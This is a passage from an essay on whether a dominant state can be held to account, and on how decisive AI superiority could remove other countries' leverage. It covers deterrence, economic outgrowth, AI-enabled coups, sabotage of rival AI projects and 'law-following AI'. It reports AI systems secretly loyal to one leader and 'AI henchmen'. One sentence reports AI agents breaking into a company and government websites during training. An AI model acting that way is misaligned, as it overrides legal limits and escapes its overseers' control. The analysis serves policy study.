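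The sceptic can reply that Truman had plenty to fear even though he had no superior. Congress could have cut off his money or impeached him, and voters could have punished his party that November. American politicians also have a reason to respect the limits on an office, because they expect their opponents to hold it one day. When these pressures are weak, presidents do defy judges. In 1861, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney's ruling that the army was unlawfully holding John Merryman, a Maryland man.

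Goldsmith and Levinson's comparison is therefore a good argument against the view that accountability needs a superior, but a poor one against the view that it needs power, because constitutions work by dividing power among people who need each other. A dominant state needs others less and doesn't expect to trade places with them soon. When Nicaragua won its case at the International Court of Justice, nobody had nearly as much power over Washington as Congress and the voters had over Truman.

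Still, the comparison suggests looking for that hold inside the state. Keohane thinks the institutions that hold powerful democracies to account most effectively may well be those with "ripple effects" within them. If an American judge ordered the government to pay the relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, it probably would. That would be an exception to the sceptic's conclusion, though it would depend on American law and judges.

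### Why the strongest state might bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers another reason to doubt the sceptic. In *After Victory* (2001) he examined what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and argued that a winner does better to offer the others a bargain than to dominate them. It accepts limits on how it uses its power, through institutions in which they have a voice, and they accept its leadership. Weaker states get some assurance that the winner will neither dominate nor abandon them. The winner avoids having to keep forcing them to obey, and although its lead will eventually shrink, the order it built may last.

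Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945. It produced nearly half of the world's output at the time, yet it tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and to many more countries through the IMF and the World Bank. He thinks democracies can make such commitments more believable because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

If he is right, a dominant state may have to keep its promises even when no rival is strong enough to punish it, because breaking them would make everything else it wants harder to get. But the bargain only protects people whose cooperation the dominant state wants. Western Europeans received a voice and security guarantees, but Guatemalans received neither, and in 1954 the Central Intelligence Agency helped overthrow their elected president.

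Self-binding also works only if a state loses something by leaving. The United States ended its acceptance of the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction with six months' notice. It has weakened enforcement at the WTO without leaving. WTO members choose appeal judges by consensus, so any one member can block the selection. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026. The appeals body has had too few judges to hear new cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing, and the winner may never get permission to retaliate. Some members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, have arranged substitute appeals, but the United States has not joined. A country in Brazil's position today could not count on the procedure that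 Brazil used.

Ikenberry could answer that breaking a bargain does its harm slowly, as other governments make arrangements that leave the United States out. That may be right, and it would matter to a government that plans decades ahead, but an administration with four years in office may leave before the harm is felt.

Ikenberry's argument also depends on the leading state expecting to decline. A state that thinks its lead is permanent has much less reason to win other states' loyalty for later, so his theory is weakest for the kind of state that most worries the sceptic.

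### How weak were the limits on the United States?

The premise that nobody can impose a penalty a dominant state must take seriously is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence. The fullest defence of a similar claim is *World Out of Balance* (2008) by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who had already doubted that governments were restraining the United States over Iraq. They examined the main constraints that theories of international relations predict, including rival alliances, economic dependence, international institutions and the need for legitimacy, and found that none did much to limit American security policy.

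The most important part of Brooks and Wohlforth's argument is their explanation of why no rival alliance has formed. Balance-of-power theorists expect other states to combine against the strongest. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this stops happening once the strongest state's lead passes a certain point, because building an effective coalition then takes too many resources and is too risky, and every potential member would prefer somebody else to go first.

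They did not claim that the United States faced no constraints or that its policies were wise. A state can also hurt itself badly without anyone restraining it, as the United States did in Iraq. Their subject was security, whereas the cotton dispute of the same decade was about trade, and there a middle-sized power found something that the United States did not want to lose.

The United States has also become a less suitable example since 2008. In April 2025 it raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China matched most of the increase and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need and that China mostly refines. In May both governments cut their tariffs sharply, and the American rate fell to 30%. The rare earths weren't the only cause, since investors and retailers were also pressing for a retreat. But China could evidently impose economic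 costs that no country could in 2003, so the United States has an equal in trade, though it may have none at sea in the Caribbean.

A rival can stop a state from being dominant without making it accountable to anyone else, so the rivalry does not help smaller countries much. China was protecting its own exporters, and nobody expected it to ask for justice for Trinidadian fishermen.

### The kindly master

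Even if the sceptic is right, the dominant state may behave well because it has decent leaders or finds Ikenberry's bargain worth keeping. Some people would then say that accountability hardly matters.

The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects this in *Republicanism* (1997). He asks us to imagine a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks it makes the slave unfree even if the master never changes his mind. The slave still has reason to flatter the master, watch his moods and avoid annoying him. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit applies the idea to states, which can also dominate each other.

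Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, recently described something very similar on his weekly radio programme. The United States had restricted visas for Antiguans, and his government was trying to change this. It had also planned to support a UN resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. Browne said the State Department then called to say that supporting Cuba would put the visa talks at risk. He told his ambassador to abstain, and the UN recorded Antigua as absent. Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba* reports him as saying that Antigua had never done anything to offend the United States and still wasn't quite sure why it had imposed the restrictions. He suspected the reason was Antigua's practice of granting citizenship to investors, which his government had already agreed to suspend.

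If his account is accurate, this was ordinary diplomatic pressure, and no one broke a treaty. Antigua gave up its vote and part of its revenue to please a government whose complaint it was guessing at. The weaker state was explaining itself to the stronger one, which is the reverse of an accountability relationship.

Critics of Pettit usually reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours less free because of a power the giant will almost certainly never use. Another objection is that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Any large enough group could gang up on any one person, so if the mere ability to interfere is domination, everyone is always dominated.

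Both replies have some force. An outsider living under a reliably gentle state is far better off than one under a cruel state, and Pettit's theory should not make us forget it. But Kramer stipulates that his giant is gentle, whereas real governments change hands, and the next leader inherits the same armed forces. For decades the US Coast Guard generally stopped suspected drug boats and arrested their crews. In September 2025 the government started killing the crews instead. It already had the missiles and drones, and no foreigner could make it keep the old practice. Two families in Trinidad lost relatives to strikes that had once been unlikely but were never ruled out.

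The objection about gangs is weaker against a dominant state than against a crowd, because the state is already organised. A crowd has to organise itself before it can hurt anyone, and its members may refuse. Part of Pettit's remedy is for weaker states to organise too, by forming blocs and working through international bodies, as European governments did over Greenland.

### The version that survives

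A state can be held to account by someone who is neither its equal nor its superior. Brazil was neither when it held the United States to account, and Truman obeyed judges who had no way to compel him. A dominant state that is immune on one subject may still be accountable on others.

Outsiders can still hold a dominant state to account, but only where someone, abroad or inside the state, can make it lose more from its conduct than it gains, and is willing to bear the consequences. Where nobody can, the state may behave well for its own reasons, but the people it affects cannot make it continue. People in Trinidad and Antigua are therefore in much the position the sceptic describes, while Brazilians and Danes are in a considerably better one.

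The claim also implies that a state's accountability depends less on its rank than on what it needs from others and whether its own courts and voters will act. A dominant state would refute this if it repeatedly gave up something it valued because judges or critics with nothing to withhold, at home or abroad, told it to. Washington's response to the European judgments on the CIA's secret prisons supports the claim. The claim's implications would be much bleaker if a state no longer needed other people's markets, money and cooperation, which a large enough lead in AI might make possible.

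## How decisive AI superiority would remove leverage

Several American companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will have such systems well before any other country, because a country with a small lead could use it to build the next system sooner and so gain a large lead.

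### How large a lead would be decisive

Most writing on this possibility uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for the holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 article from the research organisation Forethought). Later writers add that the advantage must last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely. Patell and Guest use a definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state can get the outcomes it prefers in every area of power and go on doing so indefinitely.

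Decisive AI superiority is a lead in AI large enough that rivals and markets could no longer seriously harm the state that holds it. Such a state could ignore other people's objections even if it couldn't conquer anyone and its lead lasted only ten years.

Some outsiders can have leverage over a state while others have almost none. Russia would probably threaten nuclear war to stop an American attempt to overthrow its government, but it would not do so to protect fishermen from Trinidad. Trinidadians and Antiguans already have almost no leverage over the United States, so Brazilians and Danes have more to lose from an American lead in AI.

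### Rivals' weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superhuman AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would let a state reshape the world on its own terms, from "subnuclear dominance", or superiority in everything short of nuclear weapons.

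Rivals' leverage over a state with decisive AI superiority depends on whether they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could remove a rival's ability to retaliate in three ways. It could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

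AI might help a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could combine sonar, satellite images and magnetic readings to detect the faint traces of a submarine. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, so the leading state could build new systems faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that truly effective missile defence would let a state strike first without fear of retaliation, even if the strike missed some of the enemy's weapons.

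Winter-Levy and Lalwani think disarming a nuclear rival would be harder than it sounds. Submarines are difficult to find because seawater blocks radar and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. The attacker would have to find every submarine and every truck-mounted missile at the same moment, without a rehearsal. Rivals could also jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An article on the legal website Lawfare adds that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed.

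If AI improves gradually, rivals can adapt, as they did throughout the Cold War, but if it leaps ahead within months, there could be a period before they adapt. A breakthrough in analysing intelligence that a state already collects would be especially dangerous, because rivals might not know it had happened, whereas they would almost certainly notice a continent-wide missile shield.

Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence matters less to most outsiders than the literature suggests. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power to make its government do things it cares about refusing. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it, but they do nothing for anyone in Trinidad, Lesotho or Greenland. Even without a strategic monopoly, a state could have overwhelming force against countries that lack nuclear weapons.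 The United States already had the force to take Greenland in January 2026. AI might reduce the number of Americans killed in such an invasion, because drones could replace many of the soldiers, but the invaders would still have to kill or capture Danes.

### Why governments need people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People produce things that governments can tax and companies can sell, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI did the work more cheaply, the first reason would disappear.

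Drago and Laine draw a comparison with countries that live on oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from natural resources has little financial reason to build schools, and many such governments don't. Some do better. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they fear an uprising.

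Drago and Laine are writing about a state's own people, but their argument is more worrying for foreigners. Foreigners cannot vote in the dominant state or overthrow its government, so their leverage has mostly come from being its customers, suppliers, lenders and workers. The exceptions don't help them either. Norwegian institutions made the government share oil money with Norwegians, and Omanis could frighten only their own sultan. Norway does give roughly 1% of its national income in foreign aid, but the recipients can't make it continue. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* observes that many of the people most worried about AI making them powerless may be among those best protected from it.

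Lesotho's garment workers gained by accident from the investors' panic of April 2025. If robots in the United States sewed jeans more cheaply than people in Lesotho, American shops would stop ordering from Lesotho whatever the tariff was, and another panic would leave the workers no better off.

Some foreigners would keep leverage because they have resources to sell. Drago and Laine expect land, energy and raw materials to hold their value, since AI and robots need them. China's control of rare earths would therefore give it leverage for longer than Bangladesh's skill at making shirts would. But this leverage belongs to whoever owns the resources, and ordinary people may see little of the benefit. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

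### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose a state produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, and AI lets it grow 20% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. At the start its economy is a third the size of everyone else's combined. Each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165. The state reaches half of world output when the ratio is 1, and 90% when the ratio is 9:

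- 1.165ᵗ = 3 gives t ≈ 7 years
- 1.165ᵗ = 27 gives t ≈ 22 years

By then the state's economy is about 50 times its original size. The rest of the world's output has nearly doubled, but its trade matters far less to the dominant state. After about 20 years, all other countries' economies combined are a seventh the size of the dominant state's, the same ratio as Brazil's to the United States' when Brazil won its payments over cotton. The whole world acting together might still win a concession even then, but no single country would have nearly as much leverage as Brazil had.

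The result is sensitive to the growth rates.

| Dominant state's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 10% | 13 | 38 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | never | never |

No large economy has grown at 20% a year for long. China grew about 14% in 2007, its best year this century, while it was catching up with richer countries. Aschenbrenner thinks rates in the tens of percent are plausible once robots do physical work too. Forethought's article acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

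The example assumes that one country pulls away, and Forethought offers an explanation of why that could happen. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but it could if AI and robots did the work. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would accelerate, and it would accelerate sooner in a bigger economy. But Forethought notes that countries that trade with one another grow together, so if the United States had 25% of world output and went its own way, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output before it could cut the others off without being outgrown.

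On these assumptions the seventh year of the example matters more than the twenty-second. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is impossible, so the article presumably multiplied the ratio of American output to everybody else's.)

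Forethought takes seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology, since imitating is easier than inventing. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by selling AI to, say, German manufacturers, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies shutting out authoritarian rivals, or from a leading country where a small group has seized power.

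A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* also appeared, thinks copying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human would know any secrets to leak. That seems right about the research but not the products, since anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

Current American policy is moving in the opposite direction from Forethought's scenario. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, which made some countries far richer than the rest, and describes a plan to achieve dominance partly by exporting American technology. Exports would spread the growth and give the United States customers it would not want to lose. They could also leave those customers dependent on systems that Washington could switch off. Antigua's prime minister changed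 a UN vote because of concerns about visas, and a country whose hospitals and tax office ran on American AI would have much more to fear.

Fast growth would also reduce the lenders' leverage. A debt equal to one year's output would fall to 28% of annual output after seven years of 20% growth, even if the government repaid none of it.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Insiders sometimes save outsiders' lives. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers were killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam when Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. Insiders also provide information. The army began its main investigation of abuse at Abu Ghraib in January 2004, after a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave it a disc of photographs.

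A state that replaced these people with AI would lose the few who refuse to take part or who tell others what it is doing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about domestic politics: anyone trying to seize power has needed many others to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need, particularly if they were loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, or if only a few people could use the most capable ones.

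The same reasoning applies to force used abroad, where refusal is already rare. The drone crews in the Caribbean are small, and they don't meet the people they kill. In October 2025 Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded American forces in the region, announced that he would retire about two years early. News reports said he had questioned the boat strikes. The Pentagon denied this, and the strikes continued. One person's refusal seldom stops a policy, but a government is more constrained when it fears that thousands might refuse, and an automated force would remove that fear.

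A coup of this kind would also harm outsiders by weakening the domestic checks they rely on. When nobody abroad can hold a state to account, outsiders depend on its own courts, legislators and voters, as the families of Joseph and Samaroo do now. A leader who no longer needed citizens' cooperation could ignore American judges as easily as judges in The Hague.

Reputation would probably become a weaker constraint too. Patell and Guest explain that governments keep their promises to each other partly because they will meet again, and a state that had become much more powerful than the others might not care how they treated it next time. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. They think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling by fear, but they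 doubt it would be enough on its own to make the state keep its promises.

### How close anyone is

No state has decisive AI superiority in late 2026, and the evidence suggests that none will soon. American companies make the strongest models, but Chinese companies are probably months rather than years behind. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its methods. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China also received nearly 70% of AI patents granted in 2024–25, though patent counts are a poor measure of quality.

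A small lead in AI may give little military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. It adds that AI companies' security is too weak to rule out theft by a determined government. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as steam power did, the country leading its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

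The usual reply is that if AI systems took over AI research, a four-month lead might cover as much progress as several years do now. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says that the size of the gap in capability matters, not which country arrives first. So a lead of a few months in 2026 is reassuring only if progress does not speed up sharply, and nobody knows whether it will.

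Supply chains are a firmer obstacle. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Forethought says that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of output. But it thinks a country growing very fast might accept that loss, or keep trading while it gradually reduced its dependence. TSMC has already started making advanced chips in Arizona.

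The governments that control these supplies may also be unwilling to use them as leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all rely on American military protection, as did the countries that paid for the Gulf War. So far the United States has applied the pressure. Its officials urged the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and the Dutch withheld the export licence. ASML also makes the light source for those machines in San Diego. If Washington threatened the Netherlands itself, these suppliers might well retaliate together, as European governments prepared to do over Greenland, but it is hard to imagine them stopping shipments over a boat from Trinidad.

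AI companies also need a great deal of money before they can earn much, and some of it comes from foreign investors. The Japanese firm SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in March 2025, and an Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, helped to finance OpenAI's American data centres. The companies would slow down if these investors withdrew. But the investors, like the bondholders of April 2025, care mainly about their returns. They would also lose their leverage when it became most useful, because a company with a decisive lead could pay for its own expansion.

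### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would try to stop another from building an AI system that threatened its survival. It could spy on the project, corrupt the system's training, attack the data centres' power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each side would know that the other could do this, neither would try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics and argue that the right stabilising measures would make it safer.

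A practical weakness of the theory is that the saboteur has to know when to act. A government can see a data centre from space, but it can't easily see how capable the system inside has become, and overestimating or underestimating that capability could be disastrous. Patell and Guest report that experts disagree widely about how likely such preventive attacks are. If the threat of sabotage works, it would do more than anything else described here to stop a state from gaining decisive AI superiority.

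The threat of sabotage would still be coercion, not accountability, because China would have the same reason to sabotage an American AI project even if the United States had never killed a fisherman. Only a few governments could make the threat, and they would make it to protect themselves. If the United States kept its AI programme just below the level that alarmed China, it could continue the boat strikes without any risk of sabotage.

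## What could still constrain a state with decisive AI superiority

If nobody sabotages the leading state's AI programme and its lead grows until rivals and markets can no longer seriously harm it, some constraints might still hold. Officials might keep obeying judges, and leaders might keep caring what foreigners think. Other constraints might hold if governments agree on them now, while the leading state still needs something from the rest of the world.

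### What each mechanism needs

Britain gave way over Suez because it needed dollars, and the CIA's secret prisons closed partly because the agency needed countries to host them. AI would soon remove a dominant state's need for lenders, but the state might still need other countries' rare earths for decades.

Reputation is harder to assess as a constraint. AI cannot manufacture foreigners' respect, and leaders often want respect for its own sake. But a state with decisive AI superiority could put nearly every government in the position of Antigua, which gave up its planned UN vote on Cuba to protect its visa talks. The dominant state's leaders would hear much praise and might not notice that other governments were afraid to criticize them.

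The table assumes that the state has made no special commitments.

| Mechanism | What it needs | With decisive AI superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation constraint | The state wants something that others can refuse | Mostly gone, except for scarce raw materials |
| Coercion by rivals | Weapons the state fears | Protects nuclear powers if their weapons could survive a first strike, and hardly anyone else |
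| Supervision and funding | The state needs loans or contributions | Already gone for dominant states |
| Markets | The state needs lenders, customers or investors | Fades as its economy outgrows the others |
| International courts | The state loses something by disobeying | Judges can establish the facts but not get compliance |
| Judgement by other governments | The state needs their bases, intelligence or votes | Mostly gone |
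| Public criticism | Leaders or voters care about it | May survive, depending on who governs |
| Third parties acting for victims | The state relies on helpers whom courts can reach | Weaker, as machines replace the helpers |
| The state's own courts, legislature and voters | Officials, soldiers and machines carry out their decisions | Can survive if the state's AI systems obey the law |

### Promises made while the race is close

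A government might accept limits on its future power because it doesn't know whether it or a rival will gain decisive superiority. Suppose it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and its rival has a 30% chance. It values winning without limits at 100, winning with limits at 90, losing to a rival that keeps to the same limits at 50, and losing to an unrestrained rival at 0.

- Without an agreement: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
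- With an agreement that holds: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78

With these invented numbers, the government should sign. Signing would stop being worthwhile once its chance of winning passed 83%, so anyone who wants limits has to get them early.

The weak point is the assumption that the agreement will hold. The winner of the race gets 90 if it keeps its promise and 100 if it breaks it, and the loser can't punish a breach. Both governments can see this in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, and that this can give the weaker side a reason to attack first.

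Ukraine accepted such a promise in 1994. It agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine may never have been able to fire the weapons, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but once they were gone Russia no longer had to consider the possibility that Ukraine might use them.

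Outsiders might get nothing from such an agreement, because each contender is insuring itself against the other. Trinidad cannot win the race, so neither contender needs insurance against it, and they might agree on limits that protect only each other. Smaller countries would do best to ask for protection while the contenders still want their minerals, votes or land for data centres.

### Inspectors and shared keys

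Verification would let the other parties know whether the leading state was keeping its promises. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspection could reveal cheating but could not stop either side from leaving the treaty, and the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspecting an AI programme would be most useful before the lead became decisive, while other governments could still act on the findings.

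Anyone trying to constrain such a state would probably begin with its hardware. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, explain that AI chips are easier to regulate than other ingredients of AI because authorities can detect them, count them and deny people access to them. But counting chips shows how much computing a state can do, not how capable its systems are, since a better training method could give it a large lead without any new chips.

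Shared control would be stronger, because the state could not act unless someone else agreed. Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles, and launching one required keys from both a British and an American officer. That gave Britain a veto over those missiles, but not over the many others the United States kept elsewhere. Shared control of AI would have the same gap unless it covered every system the state could use instead.

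O'Keefe and colleagues discuss chips that would run only AI agents certified by an approved body, much as an iPhone runs only apps that Apple allows. A treaty could give foreign governments some of the keys needed for certification and make each approval expire after a few months. But the chips would still be inside the leading state, which could order its companies to remove the restriction. It could also use its AI to try to break the restriction, which would become less effective as the state's lead grew.

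### Keeping the chip supply chain foreign

A more robust option is for the leading state to keep needing things it can't make. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that France and Germany could not easily arm against each other. West Germany had a good reason to join, because foreign governments already controlled much of the Ruhr's industry and joining gave it a share in that control.

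The United States has no such reason to stay dependent on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing at home. The suppliers have more reason to preserve the dependence, and Taiwan already requires TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing methods on the island. In September 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, and Taiwan rejected the proposal.

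Even if Taiwan keeps refusing to supply new chips, the chips a state already has would keep running, so the refusal would slow the state down but not stop it. ASML could put pressure on chip factories more quickly, because its machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. But an AI that could do the work of ASML's engineers would weaken both Taiwan's leverage and ASML's.

### Courts, legislatures and machines that refuse

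A state's own institutions can constrain it even when foreigners have no leverage, but only if the people in those institutions care about foreigners. No foreign government has come as close to stopping the boat strikes as the US Senate did in October 2025, when it voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end them. Two senators changing sides would have reversed the result, although the president could then have vetoed the resolution.

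A government that had replaced its officials and soldiers with obedient machines could ignore legislators and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues want to solve this problem, and they distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. A law-following AI refuses to break the law even when the person it works for tells it to, while an "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would cause that person trouble.

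A company's AI henchman would avoid crimes that investigators could trace to the company, but a government's would have less reason to, because legal immunity often protects governments and their officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think the government should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it, at least for sensitive work. Courts could also cancel regulations that henchmen had written. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces the idea to the law of agency, under which people remain responsible for crimes they commit on someone else's behalf.

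Nobody yet knows how to make AI follow the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies already instruct their agents to do so, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and several government websites during training and testing. A law-following AI also needs protection from its owner. A government can dismiss a soldier who refuses an order, but it can retrain a machine to obey, so somebody outside the executive would have to check the training.

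### Whose law the machine would follow

O'Keefe and colleagues have not settled which laws an AI should obey, but they put the Constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law first. The Constitution does little for the families in Trinidad, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under it.

Criminal law is more promising. American military law applies to soldiers wherever they serve, and it forbids murdering foreigners as well as Americans. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai, though President Nixon moved him to house arrest within days and he was free by late 1974. An AI that obeyed the same law should refuse to shoot villagers, which would be far better than holding a trial afterwards.

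The boat strikes are a harder case because the government says an armed conflict makes them lawful. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI to reject his interpretation. If Congress couldn't, a memorandum from the president's lawyers would be enough to make the AI carry out the strikes.

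They consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, but point out that many rules binding the president are unlikely ever to reach a court. American judges have dismissed many claims by foreigners because of immunity, state secrets or the limits on judging military decisions, without saying whether the conduct was lawful. An AI that predicted only who would win such a lawsuit would conclude that it could go ahead with the conduct.

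O'Keefe and colleagues also say that an AI should not count on bribing a judge, since a bribe doesn't affect whether the conduct is legal. Immunity doesn't affect that either, so the AI should ask what a court would decide if it had to rule on the killing itself. For outsiders, this would be a large improvement on present law.

One ruling could then change the behaviour of every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a danger, because it would give a single judge with eccentric views enormous power, and they suggest panels of randomly chosen judges instead. But two families who persuaded a court could also protect everyone else at sea this way.

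Existing law would still permit a good deal of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not suit actions that are harmless until machines do them at great speed or scale. American law, for example, lets intelligence agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Human analysts could read only a small part of what they collected, but AI could read all of it without breaking that rule. The paper also notes that many laws, including the law against deliberately killing civilians, depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

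Supporters of law-following AI remain cautious about it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it "plausibly desirable". It is probably the best prospect for outsiders facing a state that no longer needs them, but voters in that state would have to want it and want it to cover foreigners.

### Whom the arrangements of 2026 answer to

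The American government has so far chosen something much weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, set up internal teams to check the controls, and accept outside audits and evaluations.

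Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. Missing a deadline breaks no law. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and their promises cover their own conduct, not the government's use of their models.

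Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring lists consumers, religious organisations and AI companies among those the force will consult, but no foreign governments.

Outside evaluators could give foreigners information, one of the things they lack. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A published evaluation would be as useful abroad as in the United States. But evaluators need the company's permission to enter, and they examine what a model can do rather than whom a government has used it against.

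The United States and China have begun to answer to each other. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that Beijing's uses "AI" where Washington's uses "SI".

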